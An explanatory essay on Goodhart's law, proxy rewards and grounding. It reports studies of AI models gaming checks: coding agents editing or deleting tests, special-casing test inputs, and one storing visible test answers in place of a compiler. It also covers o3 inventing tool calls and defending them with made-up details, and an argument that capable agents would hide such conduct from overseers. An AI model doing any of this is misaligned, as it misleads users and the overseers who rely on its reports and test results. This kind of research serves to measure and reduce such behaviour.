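Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between proxy and target. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings will fail to predict damage in the severe storms where prediction matters most. This failure is harder to foresee than noise because the relationship can change abruptly. Developers who estimate f from an untrained model's mistakes face the same risk, since training may lead the model to make mistakes that weren't in their sample.

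Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the system and breaks the connection that made the proxy useful. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything. A coding agent that deletes a failing test similarly improves its test results without fixing the code. The intervention can also be well meant. If a teacher drills general exam technique, scores may rise on two different tests, but a good result on one becomes a weaker sign of ability on the other.

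Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. Byrnes's bribed examiner is another example. It is debatable whether a trained model has goals in the sense that a cobra breeder does, but training can produce the same pattern either way, because reward makes whatever behavior earned it more common.

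How much damage optimising a measure does depends on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are (the tail of the gap's distribution). For example, a step tracker that miscounts by a few hundred steps will still pick out someone's most active days. But if there is a small chance that it spends a day on a paint shaker and records 200,000 steps, the highest reading will almost certainly come from the shaker.

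### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for something stricter than a good correlation. They want to know when improving the proxy can never make things worse, whatever route the training takes. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Write J_G(π) for the true reward that a policy earns on average and J_M(π) for its proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

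J_M(π) < J_M(π′) and J_G(π) > J_G(π′).

A proxy and the goal it stands for form a hackable pair if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true value. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out only the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking of two plans.

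This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, which earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always, which earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though it earns less true reward.

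Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of policies contains an open region, in which every action probability can vary slightly in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy in the set the same score or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in even slightly different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't help, because the restricted set still contains an open region.

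If a finite list of policies includes at least two that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Limiting what a system can do may therefore make a proxy safe when refining the proxy would not.

These proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The first theorem may not cover language models. A language model chooses its words with some randomness, but it has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't adjust every probability independently. The policies it can reach may therefore not contain an open region. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of policies without such a region allow an unhackable proxy and others don't.

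The definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only problem is that the proxy fails to reward some valuable behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. So "hackable" means that there is no guarantee against reward hacking, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular system will do.

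### Four questions for any loop

These results suggest four questions to ask about a feedback loop:

1. Does the signal change when the target changes?
2. What does the signal leave unmeasured?
3. Can the system alter the signal directly?
4. When someone makes the signal and the target differ, which does the system's behaviour follow?

A signal that doesn't respond to the target is useless as feedback, however objective it looks. Developers can check the response by breaking something on purpose. If they put the February bug back into the invoicing program and all 42 tests still pass, the tests carry no information about February. Optimisation can also sacrifice whatever the signal doesn't measure, as the robot sacrifices the rooms that don't count. And if the system can change the signal without affecting the target, a high score may show only that it has found a way to do so.

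| Signal | Target | Left unmeasured | A way to alter it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on a tracker | Fitness | Strength and injuries | Shake the tracker |
| Spanish exam result | Command of Spanish | Anything off the syllabus | Bribe the examiner |
| Carbon dioxide readings | Less global warming | Methane | Interfere with the sensors |
| A user's report on a cake | A good cake | Its effect on the user's health | Put pressure on the user |
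| Test suite | Correct invoices | Dates that no test covers | Edit the tests |

Every row has an entry in the last two columns, so these signals are all proxies, including the ones that Silver and Sutton call grounded. But you can't predict how a system will behave from a list of weaknesses. The arithmetic checker with the planted flaw and Zhang's weak test suite each repeatedly accepted the same wrong answers. One model converged on exploiting the flaw, while the others showed no sign of learning to do so.

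As long as correct programs pass and wrong ones fail, an agent that has learned to write correct programs looks the same as one that has learned to pass tests. Only a case where a wrong program passes or a correct one fails can distinguish them. In a logical reasoning benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker looked only at the labels that the rule assigned. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

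Developers can do the test on a finished agent or during training. With a finished agent, they can supply a test that contradicts its instructions, such as one that expects February to have thirty days, and see whether the agent follows the test, follows the instructions, or reports the conflict. This shows what the agent does with its current weights. To find out what a flawed signal would teach it, they have to plant the flaw during training, as the researchers did with the "python" trigger, and measure the result with a check that doesn't have the flaw.

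Sometimes neither version is possible, because both need a way to check whether the target was met without relying on the signal. An accountant can check whether invoices are correct, but it may take decades to learn whether an agent has reduced global warming. In other cases the experiment itself would do harm. For example, nobody should test whether an agent will threaten an examiner by letting it try. Developers can stage the situation instead, but an agent that recognises the staging may behave differently. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to conceal what it is doing whenever exposure would get it switched off. Even a good result covers only the gap between signal and target that someone thought to create, and it may not hold after the model is trained further.

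When an assistant tries to relieve a user's headache, its goal is less pain, but its reward is the user's report of the pain. It is hard to say what experiment would show whether the report tracks the pain, because a doctor who doubted the report would have little to check it against except another report.

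## What does a tool call ground a chatbot's answer in?

A person can check whether a library is open by trying the door, but a chatbot has to look up the hours. Suppose a user asks on a Saturday in October how late the town library is open. The language model writes a search query between two markers. The surrounding program sends the query to a search engine and pastes the results into the model's input before the model answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind, with three passages pasted in per query.

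The model has no contact with the library at any point. It reads some text, and whether its answer is true depends on three links:

- Source to world: whether the library's web page gives the real closing time.
- Record to source: whether the text that reached the model matches the page as it stands now.
- Answer to record: whether the model's answer follows from that text.

### A stale page

Suppose the library has closed at 5 pm on Saturdays since September, but its web page still lists 8 pm. The search engine returns the page accurately, and the chatbot answers that the library is open until 8 pm, with a link. The user clicks the link, sees 8 pm there too, and arrives at 6 pm to find the door locked. The chatbot's answer matched the search result, which matched the outdated page. A note at the bottom of the page that staff last edited it in June might have raised a doubt, but only if the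 search results included the note.

A chatbot can also reach the same wrong answer in other ways, or reach a correct answer through a faulty process. In every row of this table, the library actually closes at 5 pm.

| The page now gives | The model read | The model answered | Failed link | Would clicking the link expose the mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pm | 8 pm | 8 pm | Source to world | No |
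| 5 pm | 8 pm, from an old stored copy | 8 pm | Record to source | Yes |
| 5 pm | 5 pm | 8 pm | Answer to record | Yes |
| 8 pm | 8 pm | 5 pm | Source to world, and answer to record | Yes, though the answer is true |

The last row could happen if the model had learned the new hours from a local news story in its training text. A strict check against the page would mark the answer as an error.

Checking more sources helps if they are independent of the library's page. Directory sites may have copied their hours from it, and if they did, agreement among three of them adds very little evidence that the hours are correct.

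### What different tools report

A calculator doesn't rely on a source that can go out of date. It will always compute 17% of 2,340 as 397.8, and a model can correct its own arithmetic against that result. The risk is that the model enters the wrong numbers. If the bill was for 2,430 and the model types 2,340, the calculator will correctly compute 17% of the wrong amount.

A clock does give information about the world, but it uses the time set on its machine, which may be London time while the user is in Denver. The reading also goes out of date. A chatbot that checked the time at the start of a long conversation may still treat it as current an hour later.

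A database query returns the rows that match certain conditions, and somebody had to enter those rows. If a query for unpaid invoices finds nothing, the model gets the same empty result whether every customer has paid or the query searched for "unpaid" in a column where the accounts staff write "open".

Of the four, web search has the loosest connection to the facts. Its results show that certain pages exist and that a search engine ranked them highly for the query, but the pages may be wrong. When they disagree, the model has to pick one.

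### Does the answer follow from the record?

Most measurements concern the link from answer to record, probably because a researcher can check it by comparing two texts. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, isolates this link by supplying the document, so errors can't come from a search. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as for a summary, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the responses. A response fails if the document doesn't support every factual claim in it, or if it doesn't adequately address the request. For example, a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy that calls it clean but with "some challenges too" makes no false claims, but fails because it is too vague to be useful.

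In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and o3 36.2%. Newer models don't always do better on this test. GPT-5.1, for example, scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. In 2026 GPT-5.2 took the lead, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

The judges' own error rates make it doubtful that the best model strays from the document a quarter of the time, as the top score suggests. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and the counts here are calculated from their published precision and recall. People rated 252 of the responses as grounded and 68 as not. GPT-5 accepted 22 of the 68 ungrounded responses and rejected 69 of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the ungrounded ones and rejected 42 of the grounded ones. A judge that approved everything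 would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini (76%), but would have caught none of the ungrounded responses.

If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose responses always stayed within the document would score about 78%, and one whose responses always went beyond it would score about 42%. o3 scored below 42%, so either the judges' error rates vary by model or many of o3's responses failed because they didn't address the request. Either way, 74.2% could be close to the highest score a model can get from these judges.

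Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the earlier version of the benchmark. The new version uses the same prompts with different judges, and these models score 74.2% and 69.9% on it. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but most of the drop probably comes from the change of judges.

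### Auditing citations

In ordinary use a chatbot finds its own documents, and the user sees only the answer and its citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public systems. Some were search chatbots, and others were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The researchers split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j, and S_ij is 1 if source j really supports statement i, with a language model as the judge. From these they calculate

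citation accuracy = Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ C_ij

citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ S_ij.

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, and four of them point to a source that supports the statement, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

These are their results for the deep-research agents in August 2025:

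| Agent | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

YouChat listed by far the most sources but left two thirds of them uncited, so the length of its list was not a sign of care.

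I would treat the exact percentages with some caution. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations should be accurate. Yet the audit found support for only 2.5% of its relevant statements, or about one supported statement in every six reports. On these averages, nearly all of its accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question, which seems odd. The researchers also couldn't retrieve about 15% of the pages, often because of a paywall, so a statement that relied on one of those would count as unsupported. When two people repeated 100 of the judge's checks by hand, their verdicts correlated with the judge's at 0.62, a moderate correlation. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. It's safe to conclude that many citations in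 mid-2025 didn't support their statements, but I wouldn't use these figures to choose between two products.

An answer can mislead by leaving things out, even if every statement in it has a good source. Of the 303 questions, 168 were about public debates and were often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The deep-research agents gave only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers to these debate questions.

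### The source that supports and the source that was used

A page can support a chatbot's statement without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model that already has "Berlin is the capital of Germany" in its weights may write that sentence from memory and then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same as one from a model that used the page.

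To look for this behaviour, Wallat and colleagues ran Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer with citations, on questions people had typed into a search engine. They took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to a different document, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was one the model had classified as relevant but hadn't cited.

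The paper's abstract presents this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often one model cited a document because of a phrase planted where it was likely to attract a citation, and ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test also assumes adding the phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Still, the result suggests that Command R+ often chose its citations by matching words. Cohere's procedure makes this easy, because the model writes an answer without citations before it writes one with them.

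Someone checking a single fact only needs a page that supports it, whether or not the model used that page to answer. Whether the model used the page matters when the facts change. If the library corrects its page to 5 pm, a model that uses the page will change its answer, while a model that answers from memory may keep giving 8 pm. Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the cited document to see whether the answer changes to match, though their experiment didn't include this test.

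### Calls that never happened

Chatbots sometimes report tool calls they never made. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code. The model often claimed to have run Python code anyway, for instance to check that a large number was prime. When a user questioned this, it tended to defend the claim by inventing more details, such as a laptop it said it had used.

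Transluce offered several possible explanations. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives no credit for admitting that a task is impossible. OpenAI's reasoning models also lost their private reasoning between turns of a conversation, so a model that had to explain an earlier answer had no record of how it reached it.

The released o3 does have web browsing and Python, according to OpenAI's system card. Some of these claims could therefore be true, but users kept reporting impossible ones, including a claim that it had made several phone calls within eight seconds.

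Later models seem to do this less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5 with reasoning deceived the user, for example about what the model had done, in a sample meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they cover more than invented tool calls.

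An invented tool call is much easier to catch than an outdated page. Every real call passes through the surrounding program, which can log it, so a developer can automatically check the model's claims against the log. A user can check them this way only if the product displays the log.

### What training on search rewards

Everything so far concerns what a model reads while it works. Search-R1 is an example of training feedback for search. Jin and colleagues gave small open models questions with stored answers, let them search as often as the action limit allowed, and rewarded them with

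r = EM(predicted answer, stored answer),

where EM, for "exact match", is 1 if the two strings are the same and 0 otherwise. The queries, the choice of sources and the reasoning earned nothing by themselves. The "search engine" was a program that looked up passages in a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

Trained with this simple reward, the larger model, with 7 billion weights, averaged 43.1% exact matches across seven sets of questions. The same kind of model got 30.4% when a program gave it passages for each question, and 27.6% when it had similar training but no search. The model also searched more often as training went on. So the reward favours using the record, at least where the record makes a match more likely.

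Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the weight update, so the model was trained only on text it had written. When they included the passages, the average fell to 34.3%. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search without showing them examples of good reasoning, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) lists several agents that learned from outcome rewards alone.

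A match with a stored answer is a proxy for a true answer, and a model gets no extra reward for checking the source. Suppose a training question asks who the British prime minister is, and the stored answer is Theresa May. The 2018 encyclopedia also names May, so a model scores 1 whether it repeats the name from the passage or ignores the passages and remembers the stored answer. A model that notices that the passage is old and names a successor scores 0.

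Declining to answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while guessing earns q on average, where q is the probability that the guess is right. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers could change this by subtracting a penalty k for each wrong answer. Guessing would then earn q − k(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% likely.

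Plain accuracy has the same weakness when it is used to measure finished systems. FACTS Search, a companion to FACTS Grounding, gives all models the same search tool and compares their answers with stored ones. o3 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus 73.2%. But o3 answered about 18% of the questions wrongly and Opus about 10%, because Opus declined more often. Opus may well be the better choice for a user who acts on the answers.

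Declining to answer has a drawback too. When OpenAI tested earlier Claude models with browsing restricted, the models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and the answers they did give were still often wrong. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more.

Neither Search-R1's training nor FACTS Search covers a question like the one about the library. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers three raters expected to stay the same for five years. This makes the marking reliable, but a high score, such as the 85.56% that Doroshenko reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 2026, is weak evidence that a model will get opening hours right. Developers could reward checking by putting an outdated page and a newer one among the search results and giving credit only for the answer on the newer page. A model might then learn to compare dates, which would help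 the library's visitors if somebody had posted the new hours online.

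## What does a passing test suite ground a coding agent in?

A coding agent can run the program it is working on and observe an output that nobody had to know in advance, whereas a chatbot that looks up a library's opening hours relies on what somebody wrote about the library. The run shows only that this version of the program, on this machine, gave this output for this input.

A test compares a program's output with an expected output, which comes from whoever wrote the test. A pass means the program produced the output the author expected for one input, and a passing suite means it did so for every input tested. The suite is therefore only a partial specification. Passing it doesn't show what the program does with other inputs, or whether the expected outputs are correct.

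### Three passes and a wrong function

Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The suite tests 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the function passes all three. But it is wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Whoever chose 2000 may have had this rule in mind, but 2000 is divisible by 400, so the function gets it right without applying the rule.

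The function is wrong in three years out of every 400, so a test of one random year has a 0.75% chance of exposing the mistake. A suite of 100 random years would miss it 47% of the time, while a test of 1900 always finds it. Programmers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage doesn't help here, because the function has only one line and any test runs it.

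How much the mistake matters depends on what the function is used for. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would work for this year's invoices, but a family-history program that used it would accept 29 February 1900 as a birth date.

The expected output can also be wrong. If the test's author believed that 1900 was a leap year, the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail. This is a particular risk when an agent writes its own tests, because it may base both the program and the expected outputs on the same mistaken belief. The run is still good evidence of what the program does, but the pass adds little evidence that the program is correct.

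### Correct patches that fail

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, relies on tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Each problem starts from a bug report or request, called an issue, that a user posted on GitHub for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before a person fixed the issue, and produces a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs some tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass. The agent doesn't see these tests, and its patch counts as a solution only if all of them pass.

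OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. But according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the remaining tests reject correct work. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

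In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation of the fix. One suite, for example, imports a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour not described in the issue. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the issue describes only one. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

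These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were hard for models. About 82 of the audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

An agent can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the human fix. The issues and fixes are public, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some of them, in places word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Such a pass partly reflects what the model memorized in training.

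OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers had marked 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or omitted requirements that the tests checked. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers chose this last fault most often, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

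On either count, roughly a quarter of the tasks have faults that should make them hard to pass legitimately. But a model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than a fifth of all tasks, so it must have passed some of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the fix or guessed what the tests required, and some of the faults may have been less serious than they looked.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests that accept wrong work are harder to notice, because there is no failure to investigate. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed while fixing the issue. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

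They then used a language model to write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the human one, and found a difference in 29.6% of cases. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct, so they examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find and fill gaps in the tests. The model wrote tests for code that a fix affected but the existing tests never ran. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

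In one of these tasks, from the website framework Django, the patch had to supply a database password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they would have failed on a password stored as a number.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human fix, so they corrected those tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, 15% of the total. The two studies used different agents and methods, but together they suggest that a passing patch on this benchmark was about 80% to 90% likely to be correct.

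Passing tests is also weaker evidence that a patch is ready to merge than that it works, because maintainers may reject working code that is hard to read or doesn't fit the project. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review agents' patches as they would a contribution from a stranger. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR doesn't claim that the result reflects a fundamental limit on what they can do, because they couldn't revise their work after comments as a human contributor would.

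### When the tests contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to find out whether agents follow the tests or the task when the two disagree. In the "one-off" version of a problem, they changed one expected output, so a test might require 2023 to be a leap year. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added another that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore means that the agent violated the specification.

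The problems came from SWE-bench Verified (349 tasks) and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest problems (103 tasks). A language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered tests that passed with either the original human fix or a patch that changed nothing. They tested eight models from 2025 and let each submit up to ten times.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 49%. The violations took four forms: changing the tests, changing how the program compares values, giving different answers to repeated calls, and treating the tests' inputs as special cases. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

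Some of these violations are worse than others. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the agents had corrected a test that was wrong. The instructions forbade this, but a programmer might welcome it. In another case, an agent that followed the faulty test claimed to be preserving compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. An innocent explanation is harder to find for a program that gives different answers to the same question so that contradictory tests both pass.

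On average, letting the agents resubmit after seeing a test failure raised their success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the violation rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The failure messages correctly reported that the program had failed the test, but they didn't show that the test was at fault. Agents also cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form, so they don't cheat only when they can't solve a problem.

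Small changes to the instructions had large effects on some models.

| Change | Conflicting tasks | Model | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
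| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. None of these changes improved the tests, so the models must have been responding to what they were told to do about a failure.

### Two experiments with hidden tests

Most real tasks have an honest solution, and an agent may take a shortcut anyway. Gabor and colleagues measured how often this happens on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, some of the tests and the script that runs them, all of which it could edit. The researchers held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. These are the results for three commercial agents on the 145 problems whose tests were fair:

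| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Special handling of the test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Shortcut that works on many inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Gemini deleted the test files only after its program had passed, probably because it was trained to tidy up. The researchers consider this and the shortcuts undesirable, but don't count them as reward hacking. Reward hacking was much more common on the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, with four cases for Codex, three for Claude and two for Gemini.

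Gabor and colleagues found that the hidden tests added little to detection. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks and three were shortcuts, but the other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

GPT-5, which read the code, did better. On the fair problems, it wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed no known hack. But people mainly reviewed programs that an automatic check had flagged, so a hack that got past every check could easily have gone unnoticed.

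A later comparison of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed no clear overall trend in reward hacking over time, though it became less common in Anthropic's newer reasoning models. Because the problems stayed the same, those models may have needed hacks less, and might still use them on harder tasks.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, make hidden tests central to their measure. Their 30 tasks require an agent to build a whole program from a written specification. The smallest takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version and the largest, an operating-system kernel, about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in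 one query. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

They ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they used with several other models. Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding program chose which version to improve next.

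Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which fits the usual definition if intent doesn't matter. But deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately without making them work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. A programmer with too little skill or time might make the same mistake without trying to cheat.

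This also helps explain why the two benchmarks' results seem to conflict on stronger models. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps on SpecBench but generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. SpecBench mostly measures whether an agent can build what the visible tests leave unchecked, while ImpossibleBench measures whether it will break its instructions to pass the tests, and a more capable agent may be better at that.

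In one blatant exploit on SpecBench, Codex was asked to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It instead wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program around Codex, kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler. The researchers work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, so at least in this case they reported an unflattering result for their own software.

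The two experiments led to different conclusions about hidden tests partly because they used different kinds. Gabor and colleagues hid a random sample of the same tests, which catches an agent that memorises the visible answers. But a shortcut that works on most inputs will probably work on the hidden ones too. Ten random hidden years would catch the "divisible by 4" leap-year function only about 7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues designed their hidden tests to cover what the visible ones didn't, which is more like always including 1900.

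The experiments also use hidden tests for different purposes. EvilGenie uses them to separate cheating from honest mistakes, although both can cause a failure. SpecBench counts a hidden-test failure towards the gap whatever its cause. Hidden tests are well suited to estimating how much of a program works, but a failed test doesn't show why the agent wrote the program that way.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

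Cheating can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of treating attempts in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
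|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

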